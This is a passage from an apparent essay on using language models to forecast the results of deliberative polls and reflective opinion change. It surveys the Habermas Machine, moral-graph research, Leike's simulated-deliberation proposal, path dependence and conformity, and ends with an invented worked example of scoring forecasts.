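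Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations (p = 0.02 for the political questions and 0.01 for those about chatbots). The control group showed no such association. The models may therefore raise many of the considerations that change people's minds in a deliberative poll.

Deliberation in the original polls also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The conversations did not reproduce this effect. The gap was 0.03 points wider afterward, which is well within chance. This could be because people who talk only with a chatbot don't meet anyone from the other party.

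This result suggests a way to forecast a deliberative poll without simulating anyone. Researchers could have a few hundred people discuss a question with a model for 10 minutes, then use their average change in opinion to predict which way opinion will shift in the larger poll. The forecast would come from people's real responses, so its success wouldn't show that the model could predict those responses.

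### Predicting which statements people will endorse

Some systems already use predictions about what people will accept. In the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024, each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several group statements. A second model, trained on people's ratings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner by treating the predicted rankings as votes. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system writes a new one.

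An earlier version generated 16 statements and chose the one with the highest predicted benefit to the group, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises*. When the researchers secretly withheld some members' opinions from that version, those members were more likely to disagree with the chosen statement. The statements therefore depended on what particular people had written, rather than just sounding agreeable.

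In the 2024 study, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views often moved closer together. This supports the claim that the system can find statements people like. But the second model predicts how people with known opinions will rate a text, not how the discussion will change those opinions. A vague statement may also win because members with different views can each read their own into it.

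*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent has to predict which arguments would persuade its user, an ability the Korean simulations lacked. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models can't serve some functions of democracy even in principle, so even good predictions wouldn't make such a system democratic.

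### Asking people which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to record how people's values improve. They recruited 500 Americans and had each choose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework.

GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when replying, and summarized the answer as a "values card". It then wrote short stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

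Their definition of "wiser" resembles a small step of reflection. Value A is wiser than value B in a given situation if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B, for instance because A makes clear what was important about B. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web search, in which an arrow from a high-ranking value counts for more. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also gets some credit for being wiser than B.

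PageRank sometimes ranked the values of people with relevant experience above more popular ones. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had considered or had an abortion. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

At the end, 89% of participants said their own value had a fair place in the graph. This shows they accepted the outcome, but not that they would keep the wiser value after thinking longer or hearing objections. GPT-4 had also written every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people either way.

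Researchers could measure this effect by having GPT-4 write a second story for each pair of values, with the change reversed. If many people approved of both stories, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than anyone's moral judgment. If people rejected most of the reversed stories, each arrow would be a correct prediction by GPT-4 of which change they endorse.

### Training a model to imitate deliberation

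The most direct proposal comes from Jan Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*. Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to settle disputed questions, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion, in the way that a group of informed citizens would. Convening a representative group costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it isn't practical for millions of such questions. He suggested four steps:

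1. Collect questions that depend on people's values.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about some of them, with AI assistants to supply facts, and record everything.
3. Fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant, based on one or two pages about that person's life and convictions.
4. Have copies of the model, each with a different background, deliberate about new questions, and combine their conclusions by a vote or a compromise.

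Leike considers three ways to check the model. Training error, the usual measure, mostly reflects whether the model chooses the right words, which matters little here. Participants could rate how well the model represents them. The best and most expensive check is to compare the simulated group's decisions with those of real groups.

The proposal includes no such comparison, and the Korean results make it look less likely to succeed. But they don't refute it, because Jang and colleagues used models that weren't trained on recorded deliberations and gave each agent only five facts about a person. Suh and colleagues greatly improved predictions of ordinary opinion by fine-tuning on survey data, and fine-tuning on deliberations might do the same for predictions of changes of mind. Leike himself lists simulating people changing their minds as technically difficult.

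He describes the proposal as a concrete but limited step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The model would represent people's present values. When those values changed, researchers would have to record new deliberations, so the system could not make moral progress faster than people do.

### How far deliberation can stand in for reflection

Even a perfect forecast of a deliberative poll would predict the result of only a few days' thought, far short of a wide reflective equilibrium. Measuring opinion at several points would partly address this. If support for a practice went from 60% to 52%, 48% and 46% over three successive weekends, each change would be half the previous one, and opinion would seem to be settling near 44%. If support swung back and forth, the first weekend's result would be little help in predicting where further reflection leads. Even if the changes shrank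 steadily, a new argument could shift opinion again.

The outcome may also depend on the order in which people hear the arguments, a problem called path dependence. Suppose a person's support for a practice starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each argument moves it halfway to one end. An argument in favour followed by one against takes it from 50 to 75 and then to 37.5. In the opposite order, the same two arguments take it to 25 and then to 62.5, so the person ends up on the other side of the midpoint.

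Organizers can reduce this problem by giving different groups the arguments in different orders. The average then doesn't depend on any one order, and the differences between groups show how much the order matters. If the differences are large, there may be no single view that people would endorse on reflection, and a good model should predict a range of views.

Longer reflection could make path dependence worse. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, whom the Future of Life Institute interviewed about changeable and manipulable values, has described an imagined version of himself who improves his values step by step. Each step seems reasonable to him when he takes it, but the final values would appal his original self. Leike similarly worries that the first questions simulated citizens ask about an unfamiliar subject could push them towards one conclusion.

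Reaching the same conclusion from different starting points doesn't prove good reflection either. On six of seven questions, the groups in the Korean simulations ended in nearly the same place whether all, half or none of the agents had started on a given side. The sealed monologues ended there too, so the common endpoint probably reflects the models' leanings.

People may also change their answers to fit in with their group. Suppose 60% of a population approves of a practice, and organizers divide people at random into groups of five. If everyone then adopts the majority view of their group, approval rises to 68% even though nobody has offered an argument. A model could predict this shift from the starting figure alone.

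Conformity doesn't always change a group's average opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) discusses older mathematical models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others. If everyone has equal influence, their opinions move closer together but the average stays the same. The paper also cites one study in which statements backed by reasons changed more opinions, and another, with 65 participants, in which personal experiences changed more.

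Private questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform, and later surveys can show whether a change of view lasts after the group disperses. A lasting change is less likely to be politeness, though it isn't necessarily the result of reasoning. The organizers of America in One Room later resurveyed 463 of the participants and 710 of the control group, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also follows people for weeks after a language model has influenced their moral views, because a brief change could be compliance.

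### When the trend and deliberation point in opposite directions

Whether a model is predicting the effect of deliberation or the long-run trend can be tested with questions on which the two move opinion in opposite directions. In the four invented items below, each figure is the percentage of people who call the act wrong. The trend column projects the trend in earlier surveys ten years ahead, and the next column gives the result of a deliberative poll held now. Models X and Y each predicted the poll result.

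| Act | Before deliberation | Trend in ten years | After deliberation | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a woman to carry a baby | 46 | 38 | 55 | 40 | 51 |
| Hiding a camera in an elderly parent's home | 65 | 57 | 74 | 58 | 70 |
| Paying someone to donate a kidney | 66 | 72 | 54 | 70 | 59 |
| Editing an embryo's genes to prevent a fatal disease | 40 | 47 | 30 | 45 | 33 |

The persistence baseline repeats the first column and misses the deliberative result by 10 points on average. Model X misses by 15.5 points and Model Y by 4. A simple score compares each model with the baseline:

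score = 1 − (model's average miss) / (baseline's average miss)

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of no change scores 0. Model X scores −0.55 because it follows the trend, and Model Y scores 0.60.

Two other shortcuts also fail on these items. Deliberation makes people harsher about two of the acts and more lenient about the other two, so a model that always predicts more condemnation gets only half the directions right. A model that always predicts movement toward the majority view also gets only half right, because the majority grows on two items and shrinks on the other two.

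Always predicting the reverse of the trend still works as a shortcut. On the first item, the trend is 8 points down, so this rule predicts 8 points up, or 54%. Over the four items it misses by only 2.75 points, which is better than Model Y. The test therefore needs an equal number of items on which the trend and deliberation move in the same direction. If researchers add four such items with changes of the same sizes, the reverse-trend rule, the trend itself and the persistence baseline each miss by 10 points on average over all eight items. To do better, a model has to distinguish the items on which deliberation follows the trend from those on which it goes against it.

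Researchers learn the effect of deliberation only from the poll, so they won't know in advance on which items it will move opinion in the same direction as the trend over time. They should register the model's predictions for a long list of moral questions before the poll begins, then score equal numbers of items where the two directions agreed and where they differed. They should also ask the model what an ordinary survey will find in ten years. On the first item, a model that distinguishes the two targets should predict about 38% for the later survey, if the trend continues, and about 55% for the deliberative poll.

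A poll the size of America in One Room would be large enough to measure changes like these. If 30% of 500 participants changed their answers to a question, the standard error of the net change would be about 2.4 points, while the changes in the example are 9 to 12 points. The number of questions matters more than the number of participants. Random guessing would get the direction of change right on all four questions one time in sixteen, but on at least 15 of 20 questions only about one time in fifty.
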